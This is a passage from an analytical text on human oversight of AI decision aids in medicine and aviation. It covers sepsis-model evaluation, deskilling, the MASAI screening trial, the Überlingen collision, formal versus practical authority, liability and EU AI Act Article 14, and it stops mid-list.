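Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It estimated each patient's risk from data in the hospital record, including antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

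They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9 per cent involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculated it three times, removing later predictions at each step:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
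|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors had also begun to test or treat | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, sepsis was about as common among flagged patients as among all patients, so an alert carried almost no information. Most cases were of this kind, since in 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

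Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published findings that it benefited patients. Both could be right, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might still help if it reaches a nurse who did not know about it or reminds a busy team to give antibiotics.

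The earlier cut-off may itself explain some of the fall in accuracy. It leaves the model with less data and, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, less time for a high score to appear. They recognised the data problem and also compared patients with similar numbers of orders. The difference between 0.87 and 0.47 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the echo than as a measurement of it.

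These results are now mostly of historical interest, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital system can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

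Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before any order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. For the cases it caught, the model reached its threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

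Doctors in that study were receiving the alerts, which makes the lead time hard to interpret. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, the model will appear to be ahead of the doctor, even if the doctor would have ordered the test soon anyway. The sepsis criteria Wong and colleagues used raise a similar problem, because a patient counts as a case only after receiving cultures and antibiotics. An alert that leads to both can therefore help the patient meet the criteria, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that the first version had already been sending alerts in the same way.

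A silent test, in which no one sees the model's scores, avoids both problems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system. Using the same definition as Wong and colleagues, they found an AUROC of 0.89. This is within the range from the four live sites, so alerts that made their own predictions come true probably do not explain much of the model's accuracy.

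The AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. That fall is difficult to reconcile with their conclusion that accuracy did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, a second measure, which tends to be higher when sepsis is more common among the patients counted, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the lactate cut-off. Both changes would make sense if the cut-off left a sicker group of patients who were harder to tell apart, so the fall in AUROC may not be due only to the model echoing clinicians' suspicions.

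The second version's predictions therefore seem to be informative before the doctors act, unlike those of the first version at Michigan. Later in a patient's stay, they could still reflect the doctors' own decisions, because the model's inputs include medicines given and procedures performed.

A warning several hours before "sepsis onset" may also be less early than it sounds. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that Epic used to train the second version of its sepsis model. An alert 4 hours before the patient met that definition would therefore have come 3 hours after the average clinician would have started antibiotics.

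### A witness who confirms a false match

Evidence can lose its independence outside medicine too. In their second case study, Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a notional facial-recognition system for police investigations. The police submit a photograph of a suspect, and the system searches a database for similar faces. The team of four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert worked from patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and government testimony, and had limited access to a real system.

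They identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. The hazards include false matches, wrongly issued warrants, and investigators who are biased by the system's output or too confident in it. In one loss scenario, the system matches the photograph to someone who only looks like the offender. A witness, unaware of the error, confirms the match, and the police obtain a warrant for an innocent person.

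The system chose this person because of the resemblance, which can also mislead the witness, so the investigator has less independent evidence than it seems. To take invented figures, suppose a witness would identify the real offender 80 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen innocent person 2 per cent of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by 40. But if the witness would pick out an innocent close lookalike 40 per cent of the time, the identification multiplies the odds by only 2. The resemblance can have this effect even if the witness does not know that a computer was involved.

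Such lookalikes are more likely to turn up in large databases. Jatho and colleagues describe one company that claims to have more than 30 billion photographs. They calculate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 of New York City's 5.4 million adults if it were used on all of them.

Jatho and colleagues write that STPA produces the scenario of the mistaken witness mechanically. Their published tables support this only in part, because all the control actions in them belong to the system's developers. The analysis traces the investigator's false confidence to the developers, who defined success without considering the harm of accusing an innocent person. This useful finding leads to requirements for how the developers measure accuracy. But the tables have no row for the investigator or the witness, so they would not prompt an analyst to ask what the witness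 saw, or whether the police had any evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face. A phone record or a receipt from another city, for example, would not share the system's error.

### Skill after exposure to AI

A human check also weakens if the human gets worse at the task. In the joint-miss calculation, the doctor's own miss rate rises, even when the correlation stays the same.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find growths. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of examinations finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4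 to 22.4 per cent across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or a seasonal effect could explain some or all of the fall. Reviewers have interpreted the study differently. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave, while *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* takes the emerging evidence as a sign that skills may degrade.

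A Norwegian trial tested the question prospectively and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
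|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between doctors (ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate was higher than at the start because the doctors with the lowest rates did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the corresponding ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is possible.

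The two studies may not contradict each other. AI helps most with very small polyps, and the Norwegian measure leaves out those under 5 millimetres, so it would not have shown a loss of skill at finding them. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, which suggests they may not have relied on it much.

AI might even help trainees build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it. Those trained with AI did better, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference.

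### Fewer human readers in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest evidence that having fewer people check each case does not necessarily mean missing more disease. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that practice or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the model marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

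Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18 per cent more, so the trial showed that AI support was not worse by its standard, but not that it was better. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists did about 44 per cent fewer readings with AI support.

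The joint-miss formula suggests how this could happen. Two radiologists have similar training and probably find the same cancers difficult, so their misses are correlated too. Replacing one of them with a model that makes different mistakes could reduce the number of cancers that both the model and the remaining radiologist miss, even if the radiologist relies somewhat on the model. An AI-supported radiologist should therefore be compared with the pair of radiologists being replaced, not with two fully independent readers.

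The result is the net change in cancers detected across all the women, so it does not rule out automation bias. Gains could have offset cancers that a radiologist dismissed because of a low score. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending the riskiest images to two readers, or show what happens to radiologists' skills after ten years of reading this way.

In MASAI, the model's score decided how many people would read each mammogram. That is a control action as well as information, so the model needs its own row in step 3. The action is unsafe when it assigns a single reader to a mammogram with a cancer that this reader will miss and a second would have found. The low score that removes the second reader may also reassure the first, so one error by the model can weaken both defences. An analyst who drew the model only as an arrow to the radiologist would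 find the reassurance but could easily overlook the loss of the second reader.

### Support that follows the pilot's own reasoning

A hospital can directly protect the independence of a doctor's judgment by asking for it before showing the model's advice. This makes the doctor look at the evidence. It also works for later checkers if the hospital hides both the advice and the first doctor's opinion from them. The first judgments also let the hospital estimate the correlation between the doctor's errors and the model's, by counting how many of the model's misses the doctor had caught unaided.

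Committing to an answer before seeing the model's advice has limits, though. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. A first judgment based on a faulty record will also repeat the record's errors. And if the doctor types that judgment into the record and the model uses it as an input, the model's advice will partly reflect the doctor's own judgment.

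In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) point to another drawback, that people get no help while making the first judgment. They tested a different approach with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, who had to choose an airport when a flight could not reach its destination. The software used a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not machine learning.

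Eight pilots used each of four versions. One showed a table of airports with no AI features. Another recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. A third, which Zhang and colleagues call continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight so that pilots could prepare their own plan, but never recommended an airport. The last highlighted possible problems during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

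In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the versions with recommendations put Hanover first. Hanover was the usual alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg were heading there too, and the software did not consider traffic. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

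| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| No AI features | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI features was statistically significant. The results are consistent with the idea that pilots do better when they reason forward from the situation instead of backward from a recommendation, but groups of eight are too small to rank the three AI versions. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

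Highlights in continuous support can also steer a decision, even though they don't recommend anything. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and some other airports. Several pilots who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe, while pilots without AI features mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all.

Pilots who asked what their airline preferred heard that Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf were all acceptable. A pilot already leaning towards Hanover could take this as confirmation, but the airline's preference contained no information about traffic. Air traffic control was the independent source on traffic, but pilots had to think of asking it.

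When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support also decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with only recommendations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many had already chosen an airport in case of an urgent problem, so they used the recommendation to check their plan.

One pilot in the study compared the problem to working with a first officer. A captain who starts by naming an airport will probably hear agreement, so it is better to let the first officer speak first. The same rule would suit a senior doctor reviewing a junior's decision.

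### Protecting the raw data

None of these designs helps if everyone reads the same wrong number. The doctor then needs independent information taken directly from the patient. The hospital could require a nurse to take a new blood pressure reading by hand before anyone decides against a transfer, and could let nurses call the emergency team whatever the score is. It also has to give staff time for this, or they will be unable to do it on the busiest nights, when the doctor is most likely to rely on the alert.

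Developers can also make a model's advice more independent of clinicians' judgment by leaving clinicians' actions out of its inputs. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and earlier visits, but no orders. This removes the most obvious way for the model to repeat what clinicians already suspect, although a nursing score can still reflect a nurse's suspicion. It may also make the model somewhat less accurate, so developers should judge such a model on predictions made before anyone has acted, when they can help the doctor most.

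In US law, software that supports clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition appears to protect independence, because it requires that the clinician can "independently review the basis for such recommendations". The aim is that clinicians do not "rely primarily" on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they developed it on and how well it performed in validation.

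The FDA's test requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. It does not require evidence that clinicians do so, or that they catch errors when they do. "Independently" here describes the clinician's judgment, not the source of the information. A doctor could review every input to a sepsis model and a clear explanation of its logic without learning that the blood pressure reading belonged to another patient. An analyst should therefore also ask which inputs came from the reviewer's own earlier actions and which the reviewer can check without opening the record.

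## Who decides when the model and the human disagree

A doctor with good independent evidence may conclude that the model's advice is wrong, and must then be able to act on that conclusion. Hospital policy may give the doctor the final decision, but that authority means little if the doctor has only thirty seconds to use it, or if the last colleague who disagreed with the model had to explain herself to a committee.

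### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is the right to choose an action, granted by a law, contract or policy. Practical authority is the ability to make that choice under the conditions of the job. Someone can have one without the other. A junior doctor may have the right to refuse a recommended dose but no time to check it. A nurse may have no right to set the dose but still decide it in practice, because the doctor signs whatever the nurse enters.

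The control structure shows formal authority, since each command arrow starts from someone with the right to give that command. Practical authority is harder to identify. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist for it as part of a framework for human oversight. The checklist first covers whether the overseer is able to act, which requires permission, skill, a correct picture of the situation, willingness, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. It then covers whether the intervention is feasible at that moment, given its effort, its cost and how often the overseer has to do it.

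Formal authority only gives the human permission to overrule the model. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### How an adviser comes to control the outcome

Suppose a model recommends a dose of a blood-thinning drug for each patient on a ward, and hospital policy leaves the dose to the doctor. The hospital can shift the decision to the model without changing the policy.

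Workload alone can shift the decision from the human to the model. If a proper check takes three minutes and a doctor has 40 doses to approve in an hour, the doctor can properly check 20 at most, and the model in effect sets the others.

The ordering screen can have the same effect. If the form opens with the recommended dose filled in, accepting it takes one click, while changing it means working out another dose and typing it in. An accepted dose looks the same in the record whether the doctor agreed with it or never thought about it.

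A hospital may also require doctors to give a written reason for every override. Developers can use these reasons to find where the model goes wrong, and the requirement may discourage careless changes. But if doctors can accept the model's recommended dose without giving a reason, disagreeing takes them more time than agreeing. The hospital could reduce this difference by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

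Managers may count how often each doctor agrees with the model. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Even without a target, a doctor who agrees with the model 80 per cent of the time on a ward where the average is 97 per cent can expect questions. The doctors in Jatho and colleagues' opioid study could similarly expect a warning letter.

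Blame has an effect that a little algebra makes clear. Let *p* be the probability, in the doctor's judgment, that the recommended dose is wrong. Let *F* be the blame for following advice that turns out to be wrong, and *D* the blame for departing from advice that turns out to be right. A doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would depart from the advice when:

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *F*)

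If the two kinds of blame are equal, a doctor who cares only about blame departs from the advice whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If wrongly departing brings four times as much blame as wrongly following, the doctor has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the advice is wrong. A doctor who is 70 per cent sure that the dose is wrong will then give it anyway. Doctors care about more than blame, but the hospital still determines whether blame encourages them to follow the advice or depart from it.

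### Signs that an organisation can measure

The overall override rate is easy to collect and says little about who is in control. Suppose that two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that the doctors on each ward override 100:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 |
| Ward B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |

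Doctors on both wards override 10 per cent of the model's advice. Those on ward A stop most of its errors. Those on ward B override right and wrong advice equally often, so their right to refuse doesn't make the advice they follow any more accurate.

To tell the wards apart, the hospital has to know which recommendations were wrong, including those that doctors accepted. It could ask specialists to review a random sample without telling them what the doctor did, or plant known errors in simulated cases. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had no manager counting their disagreements kept 65 per cent of their correct answers when the model contradicted them. If a ward's figure is much lower, the hospital should check the ward's screens and workload before blaming its doctors.

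The hospital can calculate another measure without knowing the right answer, by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to verify the advice. If this ratio is below 1, the doctor can't finish the check. The average can mislead, because a ward with plenty of time by day may have none at night. The hospital should therefore count the decisions with a ratio below 1.

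Computer logs can also help show whether doctors check the model's recommendations. If reading the relevant blood results takes 40 seconds and doctors accept most recommendations within five, they are not checking, however much time they have.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An automated system and an air traffic controller gave one of the crews opposite instructions, and that crew had well under a minute to choose between them. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard died. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published the official account in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

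Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, calculates whether a collision is likely, and orders one crew to climb and the other to descend. It follows rules that engineers wrote and uses no machine learning.

David Learmount, who covered the report for the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, gives the intervals between the instructions. Counted in seconds from the controller's first order, the events ran as follows:

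| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The air traffic controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 7 | As the Tupolev begins to descend, TCAS orders it to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obeys |
| 14 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 35 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 43 | The aircraft collide |

On the cockpit recording, one member of the Tupolev's crew points out the system's instruction to climb, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. Learmount suggests that the controller's repeated order may have confirmed the crew's decision to keep descending.

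The controller did not know he was contradicting TCAS, because its orders did not appear on his screen. He was working alone at two workstations, with parts of the radar and telephone systems out of service for maintenance. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the report criticised his employer, the Swiss company Skyguide, more widely than anyone else, and Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

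The rules gave the crew no clear answer. The BFU found that the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. James Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, while ICAO's did not address the matter. Yet the BFU, in a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, describes TCAS as a "last line of defence" and explains that its design leaves crews no choice but to follow its orders. The official name for such an order, "resolution advisory", does little to suggest that a crew must obey it.

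There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard almost collided in what Albright calls nearly identical circumstances.

Since November 2003, ICAO procedures have required pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with an air traffic instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew has reported such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its orders when one crew doesn't comply.

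The problem persisted despite a clear rule. In June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. A summary of the Swiss investigation, which Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, lists as one cause that a crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions.

### Safe orders that are unsafe together

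Neither order at Überlingen was dangerous in itself. The danger came from the combination:

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Stays level | The aircraft separate |
| Climbs, as TCAS ordered | Descends, as TCAS ordered | The aircraft separate |
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Descends, as TCAS ordered | The aircraft collide |

The table also shows why letting the human controller overrule TCAS would not have helped. The Tupolev would still have descended. The Boeing's crew had received no new instruction from the controller that conflicted with TCAS, so they would still have followed TCAS's instruction to descend. Only TCAS was coordinating both aircraft, which is a strong reason to give it priority in the last seconds.

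An STPA that takes control actions one at a time can find this scenario, but only if the analyst thinks of the context that makes the order to descend unsafe, which is that the Boeing is also descending. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) sets out a framework for finding such scenarios more systematically. The framework starts from what human teams do when they share control. They establish roles, change who has authority over which function, maintain a common understanding, coordinate, and help one another complete their control loops. Each of these can fail. At Überlingen, for example, the controller and TCAS shared control of the Tupolev without any coordination.

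Kopeikin later turned the idea into a method, STPA-Teaming, which searches for unsafe combinations of control actions. If each aircraft can climb, descend or stay level, two aircraft have nine combinations and five have 243, so the method uses an algorithm to group similar cases. In a study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The comparison is encouraging, though it comes from the method's developer.

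The need for such methods may grow. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) write that electric vertical-takeoff aircraft will divide work between people and machines in non-traditional ways, and that reproducible research will be needed to show that this is safe.

### Advisers in the cockpit and the tower

Air traffic controllers have little machine advice to disagree with so far. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools now in use identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what the controller should do. The paper comes from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership that is building software agents to control simulated traffic. Instructors graded two prototypes on exercises from the basic course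 for trainee controllers. One prototype follows rules and the other searches for the best set of flight paths, so neither is a trained model.

The assessors retested the rule-based agent in August 2025 and found its planning, coordination and controlling technique satisfactory, but still not its safety. Aircraft under its control had stayed far enough apart, but the assessors objected that it had not always *ensured* their separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that remain safe even if the controller sends no more and the wind or the pilots' reactions differ from what was expected.

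A plan from such an agent can show no conflict on the screen and still be unsafe, so anyone who had to approve it would need longer than a glance at the predicted paths to check it properly.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out six levels for AI that does more than today's tools. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) summarises them:

| Level | Role of the AI |
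|---|---|
| 1A | Machine-learning support, which already exists |
| 1B | Cognitive assistant, equivalent to advanced automation support |
| 2A | Cooperative agent, which completes tasks as the operator demands |
| 2B | Collaborative agent, which can take the initiative and negotiate |
| 3A | Executive agent, which runs the operation while a human oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Fully autonomous agent, with no possibility of human intervention |

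The important boundary for authority is between 2A and 2B. At 2A, the AI helps a person reach their own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At 2B, the person and the AI share a goal and can redivide the tasks as they work. A pilot at 2B could therefore be unsure who is responsible for a task at a given moment, which is hard to imagine with an adviser that only answers questions.

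HAIKU, a European research project, is developing assistants around this boundary. One of them, COMBI, helps a crew that can't land at its planned destination. It suggests up to three airports in less than a minute, while a crew working alone takes 12 to 15 minutes. The pilots can question its suggestions before they decide. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places COMBI at 2A/2B.

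The time COMBI saves is useful only if checking an airport is much quicker than finding one. If the crew has to repeat the search to be confident of the answer, the check takes 12 minutes too. A crew with five minutes to decide would then have the authority to refuse the advice but not enough time to judge whether it should.

dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, are applying STPA to this assistant, building on the work of Kopeikin and colleagues. They treat the pilots and the assistant as a single system, so that the analysis covers how the two share authority. They compare different divisions of the work in simulations and use STPA to identify hazardous scenarios in each. The analysis was unfinished when they described it and they gave no list of unsafe control actions, so the project shows how to set up such an analysis but not yet what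 one would find.

A second HAIKU assistant, ISA (Intelligent Sequence Assistant), works in airport towers. It is a neural network that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one aircraft is due to take off between two landings. The second arrival flies faster than expected, which makes the gap too short, so ISA moves that arrival ahead of the departure.

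*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* classifies ISA as 2A because it gives advice, but adds that ISA will change the sequence itself if the human controller does nothing for a short time. That default makes ISA a controller too, so the analyst should ask when a change of sequence would be unsafe.

In the first round of Kirwan and colleagues' tests, some participants missed the on-screen arrow that marks each change. If changes take effect by default, a controller who misses the arrow has agreed to a new sequence without knowing about it. The designers were considering clearer arrows. They could also have ISA wait until the controller confirms each change, but that would bring back some of the work ISA was meant to save.

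### The controller's options

A controller who disagrees with an adviser can do more than accept or refuse its advice. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, invented a runway-scheduling adviser to study what can go wrong when the two disagree. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In their example, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, the controller and the adviser each work out where to fit it in, and the controller chooses between the two plans.

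A model's advice can be hard to use because it changes too often, doesn't make sense to the controller, or takes too long to understand. Faced with any of these problems, a controller may stop reading the advice, including advice that would have helped, or follow it without understanding it.

Frequent changes can also leave too little time for checking. If a controller needs 30 seconds to verify a sequence and the adviser replaces it every 20, the controller can't finish the check, even at a quiet airport. One remedy is to change the recommendation only when the new sequence is better by a set margin. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This could reveal someone who accepts everything, but the airport would have to make clear that it is not rewarding agreement.

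Gaube and colleagues list six options for an air traffic controller who receives a recommendation. Their example assumes software that proposes conflict-free flight paths, which goes further than the tools that Carvell and colleagues describe. Here are the options applied to a recommended landing sequence, with what each would require in practice:

| Option | What the controller does | What it requires |
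|---|---|---|
| Accept | Uses the sequence as it stands | Time to check it |
| Modify | Moves one aircraft and keeps the rest | Knowing which parts of the plan depend on each other |
| Override | Uses a different sequence | An up-to-date plan of the controller's own |
| Verify | Asks a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff | Someone who can answer in time and knows something the model doesn't |
| Disable | Switches the function off and works manually | Permission, and recent practice without it |
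| Escalate | Calls technical support, or logs the problem for later | Someone on duty, and a safe way to work in the meantime |

Gaube and colleagues do not make clear who may disable the system. They give both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable it when it malfunctions, but their description of how decisions are made leaves activation and deactivation to supervisors. They may mean that a controller can switch off one function and a supervisor the whole system. A controller with two aircraft converging needs to know what they are allowed to switch off, and Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between the two roles as one way oversight can fail.

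### Who should answer for the outcome

The case for giving a person the final say depends on what that person can add. A doctor may know something about the patient that the model wasn't given, or recognise a case unlike any in the model's training data. A doctor who has to answer for the decision also has a reason to check it, and can be asked to explain it if the patient is injured.

The opposing argument is that the person is often held responsible without having control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator in her account absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, where public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that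 had left them unprepared.

Blame for an accident can fall heavily on the person nearest to it. In February 2004, a man whose family had died in the Überlingen collision killed the controller. Three months later, the BFU published its report, which criticized the company that had left the controller alone at two workstations.

Tom Lawton and colleagues argued in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that a doctor who makes the final decision on a model's advice may be legally liable for harm that began with the model, even if the doctor had no way of seeing the error. They also argued that the developer, who could have prevented the error, may pay nothing.

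After surveying 19 data scientists and interviewing 61 intensive care clinicians, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) argue in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* that clinicians should be fully accountable only for AI that they can interpret, predict and control. If they can't and the AI is less reliable than a person, the hospital should limit the AI's role or move the accountability elsewhere. If the AI is at least as reliable as a person, Bienefeld and colleagues suggest considering full automation.

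About nine in ten of the data scientists thought that prescribing would always need a human in the lead. This is probably the view of ten people, since one expert counts as 9.1 per cent in the paper, which fits 11 answers better than 19. One of them explained that AI tools "don't take legal liability for the decisions". On that reasoning, the doctor is there to be liable, whether or not the doctor catches any errors, which is what Lawton and colleagues fear.

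Both sides can accept that whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. They disagree about doctors who have formal authority but little practical authority, and the measurements described earlier can help here. If doctors override wrong advice much more often than right advice, as on ward A, their final say is a real safeguard and it is fair to hold them responsible for how they use it. On ward B, the doctors' final say protects hardly anyone, so holding them liable would mainly make them answer for the model's errors.

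Full automation would end the unfairness to the doctor, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice an unusual patient. It is usually better to first restore the doctor's practical authority, by giving the doctor more time or a blank order form, and then measure again.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for emergency patient triage. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

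- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

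These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most listed uses, such as triage, and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 14 does not bind aircraft and air traffic equipment directly, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

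Article 14 comes close to requiring practical authority, since a person without time to check an output cannot oversee it effectively. But it sets no minimum time for checking and no test of whether overseers catch errors. Gaube and colleagues note that compliance with oversight requirements is hard to turn into measurable criteria. A hospital could install an override button and train its staff about automation bias, yet still operate as ward B does.

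### What a written authority rule must contain

The organisation therefore has to write the missing details itself. For each decision that the model advises on, the rule should settle these points:

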